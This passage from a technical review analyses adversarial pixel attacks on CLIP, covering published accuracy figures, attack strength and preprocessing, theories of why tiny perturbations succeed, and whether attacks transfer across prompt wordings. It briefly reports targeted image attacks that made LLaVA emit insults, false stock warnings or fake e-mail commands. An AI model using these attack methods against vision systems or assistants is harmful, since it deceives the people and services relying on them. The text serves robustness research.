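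A likelier explanation is that the margins are smaller on the pets dataset. Caltech101 and STL10 contain very different things, such as ships and horses, whereas the pets are all breeds of cat and dog. Prompts for two breeds are probably closer together than prompts for a ship and a horse, which would give the correct class a smaller lead for the attacker to overcome. None of these studies reports margins by dataset, so this is a guess. The Caltech datasets' advantage is mostly against weak attacks, and accuracy on Caltech101 falls to 0.10% under AutoAttack.

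STL10, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the three datasets on which accuracy stays above 1% under AutoAttack, all consist of small images that CLIP's software enlarges to 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker can perturb an image before or after it is enlarged. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, about one forty-ninth of the 150,528 in the enlarged version. An attacker who perturbs the original can only make changes that enlargement spreads over blocks of roughly seven by seven pixels.

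This would explain why, in the table, CLIP gets 9.57% of CIFAR-10 images right after 100 steps of PGD but only 0.74% after 10. More steps should leave fewer correct images, as they do for Caltech101 and ImageNet. The most natural reading is that *Calibrating Uncertainty* attacked the small originals and *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* attacked the enlarged images. The studies' clean accuracies on the two CIFAR datasets also differ by about three points, which suggests that they prepared the images differently. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* notes that preprocessing strongly affects the results of fine-tuned models on exactly these three datasets.

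Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, directly compared perturbing images before and after enlarging them, though on a different vision transformer, ViT-L/16, which he used to tell CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. He measured AUROC, the probability that a detector correctly ranks a random pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. AUROC was 97.98% on clean images. At 1/255, it fell to 41.33% when he perturbed images already enlarged to 384 by 384 pixels, but only to 93.11% when he perturbed the 32 by 32 originals.

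Small images protect CLIP much less at 2/255. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10 images at their original sizes, ViT-L/14 scored 0.0% on all three datasets. An attacker who perturbs images before they are enlarged therefore seems to need at most one extra brightness step. Even at 1/255, small images don't always help. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to zero on TinyImageNet, whose original images are 64 by 64 pixels.

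### Why published figures differ

The choice of attack makes the largest difference. On the same model and the same 16 datasets, *Calibrating Uncertainty* reports 3.46% accuracy under 100-step PGD, 0.51% under AutoAttack and 4.06% under CW (Carlini and Wagner), which maximises a version of the margin loss instead of cross-entropy. On photographs of cars, it reports 0.02% under PGD and 2.32% under CW, and *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports almost the same figures, 0.02% and 2.38%. In both studies, PGD evidently found adversarial versions of some cars that CW missed, so when two attacks give different accuracies, the higher one reflects the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of CLIP.

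An attack's strength depends on its step size as well as its step count. Two-step PGD is common in adversarial fine-tuning, where the attack has to run on every batch of training images. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* uses two steps of 1/255 for training and ten steps for testing. When each step is as large as the perturbation budget, even 100 steps won't find a perturbation that needs finer adjustment. APGD shrinks its steps as it runs, which may partly explain why AutoAttack removes most of the accuracy that remains after PGD on STL10.

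*Numerical precision.* Graphics cards run faster with 16-bit numbers (half precision) than with 32-bit ones (single precision), but 16-bit numbers are rounded more coarsely. Between half and full brightness, a 16-bit number can take only about eight values per 1/255 of brightness. At a budget of 1/255, after APGD halves its step size five times, the step is smaller than the gap between those values, so an attack that stores the image in half precision may stop making progress. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked models that answer questions about pictures, they ran half-precision attacks first, then repeated the attack in single precision on the images that had survived. They describe the second attack as stronger but more computationally demanding.

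Prompt templates mainly affect accuracy before the attack. For ViT-B/32 on clean ImageNet, the studies report between 59.15% and 62.2%. Schlarmann and colleagues, who report the highest figure, average the embeddings of several templates for each class, while *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* describes a single "a photo of" template. That difference probably explains most of the gap. The choice of template changes the number of points lost, but accuracy under attack is near zero either way.

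Some disagreements between reported figures look like mistakes. *Calibrating Uncertainty* reports that undefended ViT-B/32 averages 3.46% accuracy under 100-step PGD in its main comparison but 0.05% in a later one, with the same budget and number of datasets. Under AutoAttack, it reports 0.51% in the main comparison and 5.58% elsewhere. The main comparison's figures are more trustworthy because its individual results average to 3.46% and 0.51%. The differences hardly affect the conclusion that CLIP fails, but they can change a defence's apparent gain under AutoAttack by about five points.

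### Random noise as a control

Slight random changes to an image do not lower CLIP's accuracy the way adversarial ones do. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports a test that changed each pixel value by a random amount of up to 4/255 in either direction. Average accuracy over the 16 datasets was 61.51% without the noise and 61.61% with it. PGD with the same limit reduced average accuracy to 0.09%.

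The noise is larger than the attack at 1/255 by either measure of size. On a 224 by 224 image, the noise has an L2 length of about 3.5, while a perturbation with a budget of 1/255 can't exceed 1.52. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size.

Noise changed accuracy on some datasets more than it changed the average. It lowered accuracy by about four points on CIFAR-10 and six on TinyImageNet, and raised it from 42.59% to 53.24% on the satellite images. But accuracy did not collapse on any dataset as it did under attack.

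The same experiment suggests that an attack can survive being saved as an ordinary image file, because small random disturbances don't seem to undo it. Rounding moves a pixel value by at most half a step. The researchers added noise up to eight times that large to images already attacked at 1/255, and average accuracy rose only from 2.70% to 3.86%.

Rounding is deterministic, though, and its effect depends on how the attacker reached the final image. If PGD starts from the unaltered 8-bit image and takes steps of exactly 1/255, every pixel value stays a multiple of 1/255 and rounding changes nothing. APGD's shorter steps can leave values between those multiples, which rounding would change. An attacker can check by running CLIP on the rounded image before using it. All of this assumes that the file holds the 224 by 224 input itself. If the attacker saves a larger photograph, CLIP's software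 will resize it and blend neighbouring pixels, so the attacker would have to include the resizing in the gradient calculation.

### Several labels and chosen outputs

CLIP's performance falls more gradually when a photograph has several correct labels. *Calibrating Uncertainty* tests this on COCO, whose photographs usually show more than one kind of object. It scores CLIP by F1, which combines the share of CLIP's top three labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that appear among those three. Under a 100-step CW attack, undefended CLIP's F1 falls from 45.90% to 25.52% at 1/255, 10.19% at 2/255 and 3.89% at 4/255.

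The smallest budget leaves more than half of the original score, compared with almost nothing on the single-label datasets. The attack is harder here because reducing the score to zero requires pushing every correct label out of the top three, rather than one label out of first place. CW was also the weakest of the three attacks on the single-label datasets, so AutoAttack might well reduce the score further.

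Targeted success rates at these budgets are harder to find, and the best figures are still from the attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues ran on LLaVA. In the shorter runs, with 500 steps at 2/255, success depended heavily on the target sentence. An insult to the user worked on all 25 test images, a false warning about the stock market on 19, and a fake command to an e-mail program on 7.

### Does CLIP give any warning?

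Wrong labels do more harm when CLIP is confident in them, and *Calibrating Uncertainty* finds that attacks often raise its confidence. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, CLIP's predictions can be more certain for attacked images than for clean ones under both AutoAttack and CW, and the same trend appears on several other datasets. This makes sense for an attack that raises the cross-entropy loss, because it keeps lowering the probability of the true class after the label changes. A lead of a few hundredths in cosine similarity is then enough for CLIP to report near-certainty in a wrong class.

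A user might instead ask CLIP whether an image belongs to any of the expected classes, a check known as out-of-distribution detection. Fort attacked this check using CIFAR-100 as the expected data and CIFAR-10 as the unexpected data. The two are hard to tell apart because both contain small photographs of everyday things and differ mainly in their subjects. CLIP needed no training for the task. Fort scored each image by taking its highest similarity to any CIFAR-100 class name and subtracting its highest similarity to any CIFAR-10 class name. A high score marks an image as expected.

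On clean images, this score reached an AUROC of 94.68%, where 50% is chance. Fort then perturbed 128 CIFAR-10 images with repeated small gradient steps so that they would pass as CIFAR-100. At 1/255, AUROC fell below 10%, which means that in more than nine pairs out of ten, the perturbed CIFAR-10 image scored as more like CIFAR-100 than the real CIFAR-100 image did.

Fort ran comparable attacks on detectors built from a ViT-L/16 further trained on CIFAR-100. At the same budget, their AUROC fell to 27.48%, 41.33% or 71.84%, depending on how he turned the network's output into a score. CLIP was the least robust detector he tested. The detectors differ in scoring method as well as network, since CLIP's score uses only class names while the others use labelled training images. But before the attack, the CLIP detector was slightly more accurate than the one that fell to 27.48%, so its performance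 on clean images did not indicate how badly it would do under attack.

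## Why does so small a change move CLIP's embedding so far?

Changing each pixel value in an image by one brightness step can alter CLIP's label because there are about 150,000 values, and an attacker can make all the changes push the embedding in the same direction. This explanation also applies to most other image classifiers, and it doesn't explain why CLIP's image encoder responds so strongly to faint patterns. Different researchers have blamed the narrow range of CLIP's similarities, the separation between its image and text embeddings, the huge variety of inputs that match a phrase, image details that people don't notice, and contrastive training itself, in which the model learns by distinguishing matching pairs from mismatched ones.

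### Many small pushes

Let $g$ be the gradient of the margin, with one entry $g_i$ for each pixel value. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the margin changes by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. If no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the largest possible fall is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big(-\sum_i g_i\delta_i\Big)=\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

A single FGSM step on the margin achieves it. The sum of absolute values is the L1 norm, $\|g\|_1$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derive the same result for a classifier's loss in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They point out that the effects of adversarial noise at different pixels add up, while those of random noise mostly cancel.

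The photograph of a dog has a margin of 0.04. For a perturbation of 1/255 per value to close that margin, the L1 norm of the margin's gradient has to be 0.04 × 255 = 10.2, an average of about 0.000068 for each of the image's 150,528 values. On a linear estimate, changing one value all the way from 0 to 255 would move the margin by only about 0.000068, but changing every value by one step in the direction that lowers the margin would close it.

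If every value instead moves by one step in a random direction, the margin typically changes by $\varepsilon$ times the L2 norm of the gradient. For an evenly spread gradient, the L2 norm is smaller than the L1 norm by a factor of $\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388$, so the margin would typically change by about 0.0001. This explains why random noise of up to 4/255 left CLIP's average accuracy unchanged while attacks at a quarter of that size destroyed it. The factor is smaller if the gradient is uneven. If only 1% of the values had any influence, it would be about 39.

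Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also offer a reason for large L1 norms. An artificial neuron connected to $d$ pixel values normally starts training with weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, which keeps its output at a steady scale. The L1 norm of its gradient is then about $d\times 1/\sqrt{d}=\sqrt{d}$, so it grows with the size of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to $d$, but they had not allowed for the weights shrinking as $d$ rises.

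Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the square-root rule for a wide class of untrained networks, and their experiments show that it persists after training unless training strongly penalises large gradients. They also found that continuing to train after the training loss had stopped falling could improve test accuracy, but made the gradients much larger. The proof doesn't cover the vision transformers in most CLIP models, so for CLIP the rule is a plausible guess.

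The explanation so far treats the margin as a linear function of the pixels. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* objects that linearity can't explain why PGD beats FGSM. The objection is fair, but FGSM's single step can do most of the damage that PGD does. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) tested both attacks at 1/255 on classifiers trained with ImageNet labels. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, FGSM reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 11.5% and PGD reduced it to 0.7%. For the transformer ViT-B/16, FGSM reduced accuracy from 81.1% to 43.4% and PGD reduced it to 27.5%. The drop from FGSM was therefore 86% as large as the drop from PGD for ResNet-50 and 70% as large for ViT-B/16.

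Successful attacks on CLIP give a lower bound on the size of its gradient. If changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 closes a margin of 0.04, the L1 norm of the margin's gradient must average at least 10.2 along the straight line from the clean image to the attacked one, however curved the margin is as a function of the image.

### Is the range of similarities too narrow?

Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, found that for ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, the average cosine similarity was 0.20 between an image and a class prompt, and only 0.26 between an image and its correct prompt. The median margin was 0.005, an eighth of the dog's, although the median includes images that CLIP already misclassifies. With a perturbation limit of 1/255, a gradient with an L1 norm of about 1.3 would close such a margin.

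White noise matches a vague prompt surprisingly well in CLIP. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, by Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli, reports that white noise has a similarity of about 0.25 to a prompt such as "an image of a cat", compared with about 0.3 for a natural image. With a long, detailed prompt, the similarity for noise drops to about 0.17.

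It is tempting to conclude that CLIP is easy to attack because everything lies so close together. But cosines have no natural scale here. If CLIP multiplied all its similarities by ten, the dog's margin would be 0.4, every gradient would also be ten times larger, and the same perturbation would produce the same wrong label. The useful quantity is the margin divided by its gradient. Write $\phi(x)$ for the image embedding scaled to length 1, $d=t_y-t_k$ for the difference between the embeddings of the true prompt and a wrong one, and $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of $\phi$ with respect to the pixels. The budget needed to close the margin is roughly

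$$\varepsilon^*\approx\frac{\phi(x)\cdot d}{\|J^{\top}d\|_1}$$

Halving $d$ halves both the numerator and the denominator, so two prompts with similar embeddings give a small margin, but one that also responds less to changes in the pixels. An image is vulnerable when small pixel changes can move its embedding far along $d$ relative to how far it already lies on the correct side.

Not all margins are small. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) compared ten famous paintings with their titles and artists. The *Mona Lisa* had a similarity of 0.32 to its own title and at most 0.19 to the other nine, a margin of 0.13.

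In the same study, Freiberger and colleagues started from a random image and adjusted its pixels to match all ten titles at once. The result had a similarity of 0.54 or 0.55 to every title, compared with 0.27 to 0.33 for the real paintings. When they started from an existing picture and changed each pixel value by at most 15/255, they reached similarities of 0.45 to 0.49. CLIP's similarities therefore fall in a narrow range for ordinary images, but pixel changes can move the embedding far enough to produce much higher ones.

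### The gap between images and texts

Even a perfect caption has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its image, an angle of about 73 degrees, because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. It seems odd because training is supposed to bring matching pairs together.

*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) explains how the gap between image and text embeddings can survive training. Before training, the image encoder maps all images into one tight cluster and the text encoder maps all texts into another. The loss only requires each image to be closer to its own caption than to the other captions. Early training flattens both clusters along the line that joins them. After that, under certain conditions, the pull of the matching caption and the push of the others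 cancel along this line. Training then aligns images and texts in every other direction but leaves the gap in place, with the loss close to zero. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained even in a simulation designed to remove its suspected causes, including the separate starting clusters. It attributes the gap to contrastive training itself and proposes calling it the "contrastive gap".

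*FoCLIP* (2025) repeats a claim from earlier work that CLIP's vulnerability to attack very likely comes from this gap. For small pixel perturbations, the geometry of classification counts against it. Suppose we close the gap by adding the same vector $v$ to every prompt embedding. The margin becomes

$$\phi(x)\cdot(t_y+v)-\phi(x)\cdot(t_k+v)=\phi(x)\cdot(t_y-t_k)$$

The vector cancels, so the margin stays the same for every image, attacked or not, as long as the shifted embeddings are not rescaled to length 1. Chowers and colleagues prove a similar result for nearest-neighbour classification, provided the shift is at right angles to the directions in which the prompts differ. They use it to show that closing the gap doesn't reduce clean accuracy. The proof holds for any image embedding, including an attacked image's, so the same shift can't undo a pixel attack.

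Chowers and colleagues prove that closing the gap makes a model more robust to random noise added to the text embeddings. This noise tilts the boundary between two classes, and the tilt shifts the boundary more at image embeddings that lie farther from the texts. Their experiments confirm the benefit for Gaussian noise, for embeddings stored at low precision and for reworded answers in a question-answering test. Neither the proof nor the experiments cover an attacker who changes pixels.

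Freiberger and colleagues provide the experimental evidence for blaming the gap between image and text embeddings. They tried to make one image that would rank first in searches for many different phrases. Their best fooling image outscored 99.92% of the real photographs in 25 targeted ImageNet classes. When they moved the image and text embeddings towards each other by a quarter of the gap vector, this fell to 3.2%. An image made against the shifted model still outscored 63.2% of the photographs.

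A search compares many images with one text, so an image with an abnormally high similarity outranks all the others. The gap helps such an image because it keeps ordinary photographs at a similarity of about 0.3, which leaves room to score higher. Classification compares one image with many texts, so raising its similarity to all of them by the same amount doesn't change the predicted class. Freiberger and colleagues also got poor results when they limited the perturbation to 10/255 or less, so their attack provides little evidence about changes of one or two steps.

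### Images that match a phrase without showing it

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli propose a geometric explanation. They use "perceptual manifold" for the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a concept, including inputs that no camera would produce. If the manifold for "cat" extends through almost all of image space, then any picture of a dog should be close to an input that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

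For CLIP, the set for a text $t$ is defined as all images whose cosine similarity to $t$ is at least 0.6. This is twice the value for a typical matching photograph, so ordinary photographs of cats don't belong to the set for "a photo of a cat". Each sample starts as uniform random noise, and gradient ascent raises its similarity to $t$ until it reaches 0.6, keeping the pixel values in the valid range.

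They measure the dimension of the samples with the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ are the variances of the samples along the principal axes of their spread, the ratio is

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Samples that vary equally along three axes and not at all along the others have a ratio of 3. If almost all the variation lies along one axis, the ratio is close to 1.

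For ViT-B/32, the ratio was over 135,000 out of a possible 150,528. Photographs of the same kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, had a ratio of about 20. A second estimate, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 3,450 for CLIP's samples and about 45 for photographs. In a smaller version with 32 by 32 images, CLIP's samples for "a photo of a cat" had a ratio of 2,650 out of 3,072, compared with 10 for real cats. The samples looked like noise to people.

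As a control, the researchers used the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The set for this prompt had about the same dimension as the sets for real concepts, so the high dimension does not depend on what the prompt means.

To connect dimension with vulnerability, they work out a simplified case in which the set is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions inside a $D$-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

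$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's effective radius. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds a sixth to the squared distance. With 3,072 dimensions and axes of the length they chose, the squared distance is about 500 for a thin ellipsoid and about 50 for one that extends in every direction.

In a test of this prediction on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, more robust classifiers had lower-dimensional sets, and gradient ascent had to travel farther from the starting noise to reach them. The ratio was about 3,060 for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust ones. ImageNet classifiers showed the same pattern. But the comparison did not include CLIP, and the robust classifiers were robust mostly because of adversarial training, which may lower the dimension as a side effect.

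The measurement also needs careful interpretation, because the set strictly has all 150,528 dimensions for any continuous encoder whose score exceeds 0.6 for at least one image. A small enough change to such an image keeps it above the threshold. The result therefore depends on how widely the samples spread, and they start as uniform noise, which has the maximum participation ratio. If gradient ascent moves each starting image only a little, the samples will keep most of that spread. This would explain why they look noisy and the result with the gibberish prompt.

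Starting from noise doesn't guarantee a high ratio, though, since samples from the most robust classifiers also started as noise and ended with a ratio of about 250. But the ratio may largely reflect how little an input has to change to get the desired output from the network, which is what the theory sets out to explain. Extending in many directions doesn't guarantee nearness either, because a tiny ball extends in every direction and can still be far from everything else. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli acknowledge that dimension alone doesn't determine distance.

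Their result adds to the work of Inkawhich and colleagues, who turned noise images into confident matches for chosen classes. An attacker can reach such images from random starting points throughout image space, even for a phrase that describes nothing, so they are not rare.

### Details that people don't see

According to a better-known theory, the perturbations carry real information. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trace this theory to Ilyas and colleagues (2019). For a task with two labels, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature $f$ is useful if the average of $y\,f(x)$ is positive, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is non-robust if an attacker can remove this agreement with small changes to $x$. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize it for using such features.

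Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building training images that contained only the non-robust features of an existing network. The images looked meaningless, but a new network trained on them classified ordinary photographs well. On this view, an adversarially perturbed photograph of a dog contains real signs of "cat" that people can't see.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with other training methods. They extracted features from a supervised network, which learns from labelled images, and used them to train encoders with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses images without labels. On CIFAR-10, an encoder trained on the non-robust features reached 43% of the accuracy of one trained on the original images, while an encoder trained on the robust features reached 79%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. They also found that the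 supposedly robust features gave little protection against AutoAttack.

This weakens the claim that non-robust features are a property of the images alone. CLIP may still rely on non-robust features of its own, because its training rewards any detail that helps to pick out the right caption, whether or not people can see it. A direct test would be to extract non-robust features from CLIP and train a new caption-matching model on them.

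Nie and colleagues looked for such features in CLIP by spatial frequency. Low frequencies in an image are broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies are fine texture and sharp edges. They found that the gradient of CLIP's loss extends well into the middle and high frequencies. When they filtered out those frequencies, the embeddings of clean images changed gradually, but those of attacked images changed abruptly, even when the attack's budget was 1/255. An attack confined to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255.

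Natural images have much less power at high frequencies than at low ones. A change of one brightness step may therefore be tiny compared with the broad shapes in a photograph but sizeable compared with its finest texture. If CLIP relies on texture, this would help explain why such a faint pattern moves its embedding so far.

Attacks don't need fine patterns, however. A 32 by 32 image can hold a pattern of at most 16 cycles across, compared with 112 for a 224 by 224 image. The perturbations that Schlarmann and colleagues made on 32 by 32 CIFAR images were therefore coarse once enlarged, apart from artifacts of the enlargement, yet they defeated ViT-L/14 completely at 2/255. Enlarged CIFAR images are blurred, which may make them easier to attack than ordinary photographs, but the result suggests that CLIP's weakness isn't confined to fine texture.

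Results from other tasks are mixed too. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) found that adversarial noise was concentrated at medium-low frequencies against CLIP-based detectors and at medium-high frequencies against convolutional ones. The paper attributes the difference to architecture, since transformers capture fine detail less well. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that an ordinary supervised ViT-B/16 also relies strongly on middle frequencies, so the pattern isn't peculiar to CLIP.

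Some of the embedding's movement seems to reflect the presence of noise, regardless of what the picture shows. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) passed images attacked using other classifiers, mostly at 8/255, through CLIP and found that the embeddings shifted in a consistent direction. A simple detector based on this shift separated FGSM images from clean ones with an AUROC of 93.9%, but scored only about 66% on two attacks that search for the smallest change needed to fool a classifier. A shift shared by all attacked images need not change the label, so the total distance an embedding moves is a poor measure of the risk of misclassification.

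*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on useful hidden features. It starts from the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features must overlap. On ordinary images the overlap causes little interference. But an attacker can slightly disturb many unrelated features that overlap with the target, so that the interference adds up. This would produce a large L1 norm without any hidden signs of "cat". Experiments on toy models and on ResNet18, a small image classifier, support a causal link between this overlap and adversarial examples, but they don't include CLIP.

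### Does contrastive training make it worse?

Gupta and colleagues argue that image-only contrastive training makes models vulnerable to small perturbations because of what they call false negatives. The training pulls two altered copies of one photograph together and pushes all other photographs away, so it separates pictures of different dogs even though they belong to the same class. As a result, the embeddings spread out evenly, classes become wide and loosely separated, and many images end up near a class boundary.

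A test of this on CIFAR-10 compared two models with the same network architecture and similar training schedules. In the supervised contrastive model, which uses labels to avoid pushing members of a class apart, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class. In the self-supervised model, which has no labels, the ratio was 1.19. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, the supervised model kept 24.3% accuracy and the self-supervised model kept 13.7%. Removing likely false negatives during training closed up to 68% of the robustness gap.

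The next table shows the percentage accuracy they measured for ready-made ImageNet models under PGD. These models differ in more than their training objective, so the comparison is less controlled.

| Network | Training | Clean | 0.25/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 76.71 | 28.22 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR (contrastive) | 68.95 | 10.89 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV (spreads images evenly over clusters) | 75.34 | 11.73 | 0.20 |
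| ResNet-50 | BYOL (no pushing apart) | 74.56 | 32.61 | 1.89 |
| ViT-B/16 | supervised | 81.07 | 59.57 | 27.53 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCoV3 (contrastive) | 76.66 | 39.89 | 2.42 |
| ViT-B/16 | DINO (no pushing apart) | 77.99 | 57.95 | 14.14 |

BYOL and DINO also learn without labels, but they don't push different images apart, and both are more robust than the contrastive model with the same architecture. SwAV has no contrastive loss but spreads the embeddings evenly, and it is about as vulnerable as SimCLR. Both comparisons suggest that the extra weakness comes more from the even spread of embeddings than from the lack of labels.

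CLIP's training should also produce false negatives. In batches as large as CLIP's, a photograph of a dog will often appear alongside captions of other dogs, and the loss pushes its embedding away from theirs. But training on captions also groups images by subject in a way that SimCLR's training does not, so the size of the effect in CLIP is uncertain.

Contrastive training can't be the main cause in every architecture, since the supervised ResNet-50 keeps only 0.65% accuracy at 1/255. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli also found a participation ratio of over 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50, close to CLIP's. Among the ResNets, the training method makes a clear difference only at a quarter of a brightness step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. Among the transformers, the difference is still large at a full step, where the supervised model keeps 27.5% accuracy and the contrastive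 one keeps 2.4%. Most CLIP models use transformers, so contrastive training may well be part of the reason they keep almost no accuracy at 1/255.

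## Does the attack still work when the class is worded differently?

The attack usually still works. Changing the template around the class name, for example from "a photo of a dog" to "an image of a dog", hardly weakens it, and an attacked image that CLIP classifies as a "frog" can also be classified as a "toad". Long descriptions seem to weaken the attack more, though there is little evidence on them. This matters because an attacker may not know the prompts, which a company that runs CLIP can keep private.

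### From "frog" to "toad"

Fort raised this question in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* in January 2021, a week after OpenAI announced the model. He tested CLIP on CIFAR-10, using only class names such as "airplane" and "deer" as prompts, and it classified 87.37% of the unaltered images correctly. For each attack, he chose a target class and used gradient steps to change the image so that the cross-entropy loss for that class fell. CLIP typically gave the target class a probability above 90% in fewer than 100 steps.

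He then kept the attacked images and replaced the class names with related ones, such as "kitty" for "cat". An airplane image altered to be classified as "frog" was classified as "toad" with the new list. He also tried replacing the names with long descriptions. An airplane image altered to be classified as "deer" matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", while the unaltered image matched "vehicle that flies in the air". The attacks still carried over to these vague descriptions, but "to a much lower extent".

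Fort concludes that the attacked image looks like the target class to CLIP, and that the error isn't specific to one label. His evidence consists of examples without success rates, and he didn't limit how much the pixels could change. Freiberger and colleagues later found that their fooling images also matched prompts related to the ones they had targeted. A perturbation can also override a word written in the picture. In a follow-up post, *Pixels still beat text*, Fort put a sticker spelling "BIRD" on a photograph of a dog, which CLIP then labelled a bird. He then changed the label to frog with a pixel attack.

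The attack may still work under a new wording partly because it goes further than it needs to. At CLIP's usual temperature, a target class with a probability above 90% leads every other class by at least 0.022 in cosine similarity. A new wording has to cancel that lead before the label changes.

### Two richer measures of similarity

Zhang and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in their 2026 work on fine-tuning. They used PGD on images from six ImageNet animal classes to lower each image's similarity to a single template for its true class, such as "A photo of a {label}". They then compared the clean and attacked images on three measures of how well an image matches its true class.

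| Measure | Text for the class | Part of the image | Attacked images with a lower match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP similarity | one template | whole image | 100% |
| CuPL | descriptions written by a language model | whole image | 64.8% |
| WCA | similar descriptions | many separate patches | 28.6% |

CuPL (customized prompts via language models) replaces "A photo of a platypus" with sentences such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill". WCA (weighted visual-text cross alignment) compares such descriptions with patches cropped from the image and weights some pairs more than others. By this measure, most of the attacked images matched their true class at least as well as the clean ones did. Zhang and colleagues infer that the attack overfits to the template's wording and may fail to fool CLIP when the text is more detailed.

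Only the CuPL result isolates the effect of the wording. WCA also crops the image, which disturbs a perturbation that the attacker calculated for the whole picture. *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a defence applied when the model is used, shows how large this effect can be. One of its baselines keeps the prompt unchanged and averages CLIP's predictions over randomly altered copies of each image, which the attacker had not prepared for. On seven datasets, this raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 CLIP on attacked images from 0.5% to 44.8%. (These averages leave out an eighth dataset, of aircraft, on which attacked and clean accuracy are identical for every method, as if the attack had never run.) Much of the drop from 64.8% to 28.6% could therefore come from the cropping.

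### Do the two findings conflict?

Fort recorded which label CLIP chose, while Zhang and colleagues recorded whether the image's similarity to the true class fell. An attack can change the label without lowering that similarity. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.31 to the descriptions of a dog and 0.28 to those of a cat, and an attack changes these to 0.32 and 0.36. CLIP now labels the photograph a cat, but the attack would count as a failure in the table above because the similarity to dog rose. An attack can also lower both similarities and leave dog ahead, in which case it would count as a success although the label hasn't changed. The figures of 64.8% and 28.6% therefore aren't success rates, and the accuracy under the richer descriptions could be higher or lower than a reader might infer from them.

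The attacks also had different aims. Fort's cross-entropy loss raised the target class's score relative to nine other classes, so the attack had to move the image embedding in a direction that separates frogs from airplanes. The embedding of any sensible description of a frog should lie roughly in that direction. The attack by Zhang and colleagues only had to reduce the image's match with one sentence, which it could do without moving the embedding towards any other animal. As the dog, cat and truck prompts showed, such an attack can fail to change the label even under its own wording, so it is a poor test of whether changed labels carry over to other wordings.

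Both studies found that long descriptions weaken the effect of an attack made with short ones. Neither ran the experiment that would connect them, which is to make a cross-entropy attack against ordinary templates and then classify the attacked images with CuPL descriptions for every class.

### Attacking with one template and classifying with another

Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested this for ordinary templates in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*. They made attacked images with each of six templates and classified every set with all six. The table gives accuracy on the attacked images in per cent, averaged over 11 datasets, for ViT-B/32 under 100-step PGD. The random-letter template was "nsek ljsd iofw enjk" and the random-digit template was "9765 2346 1231 0897", each followed by the class name.

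| Victim's template | Attack: name only | Attack: "a photo of a" | Attack: "an image of a" | Attack: "this is a photo of a" | Attack: random letters | Attack: random digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 9.97 | 10.47 | 10.53 | 10.62 | 12.18 | 11.25 |
| "a photo of a" | 11.32 | 10.40 | 10.59 | 10.67 | 13.61 | 12.56 |
| "an image of a" | 11.16 | 10.47 | 10.42 | 10.71 | 13.40 | 12.36 |
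| "this is a photo of a" | 11.45 | 10.55 | 10.70 | 10.61 | 13.81 | 12.61 |
| Random letters | 9.52 | 9.72 | 9.73 | 9.77 | 8.53 | 9.59 |
| Random digits | 9.89 | 10.16 | 10.16 | 10.23 | 11.07 | 9.40 |

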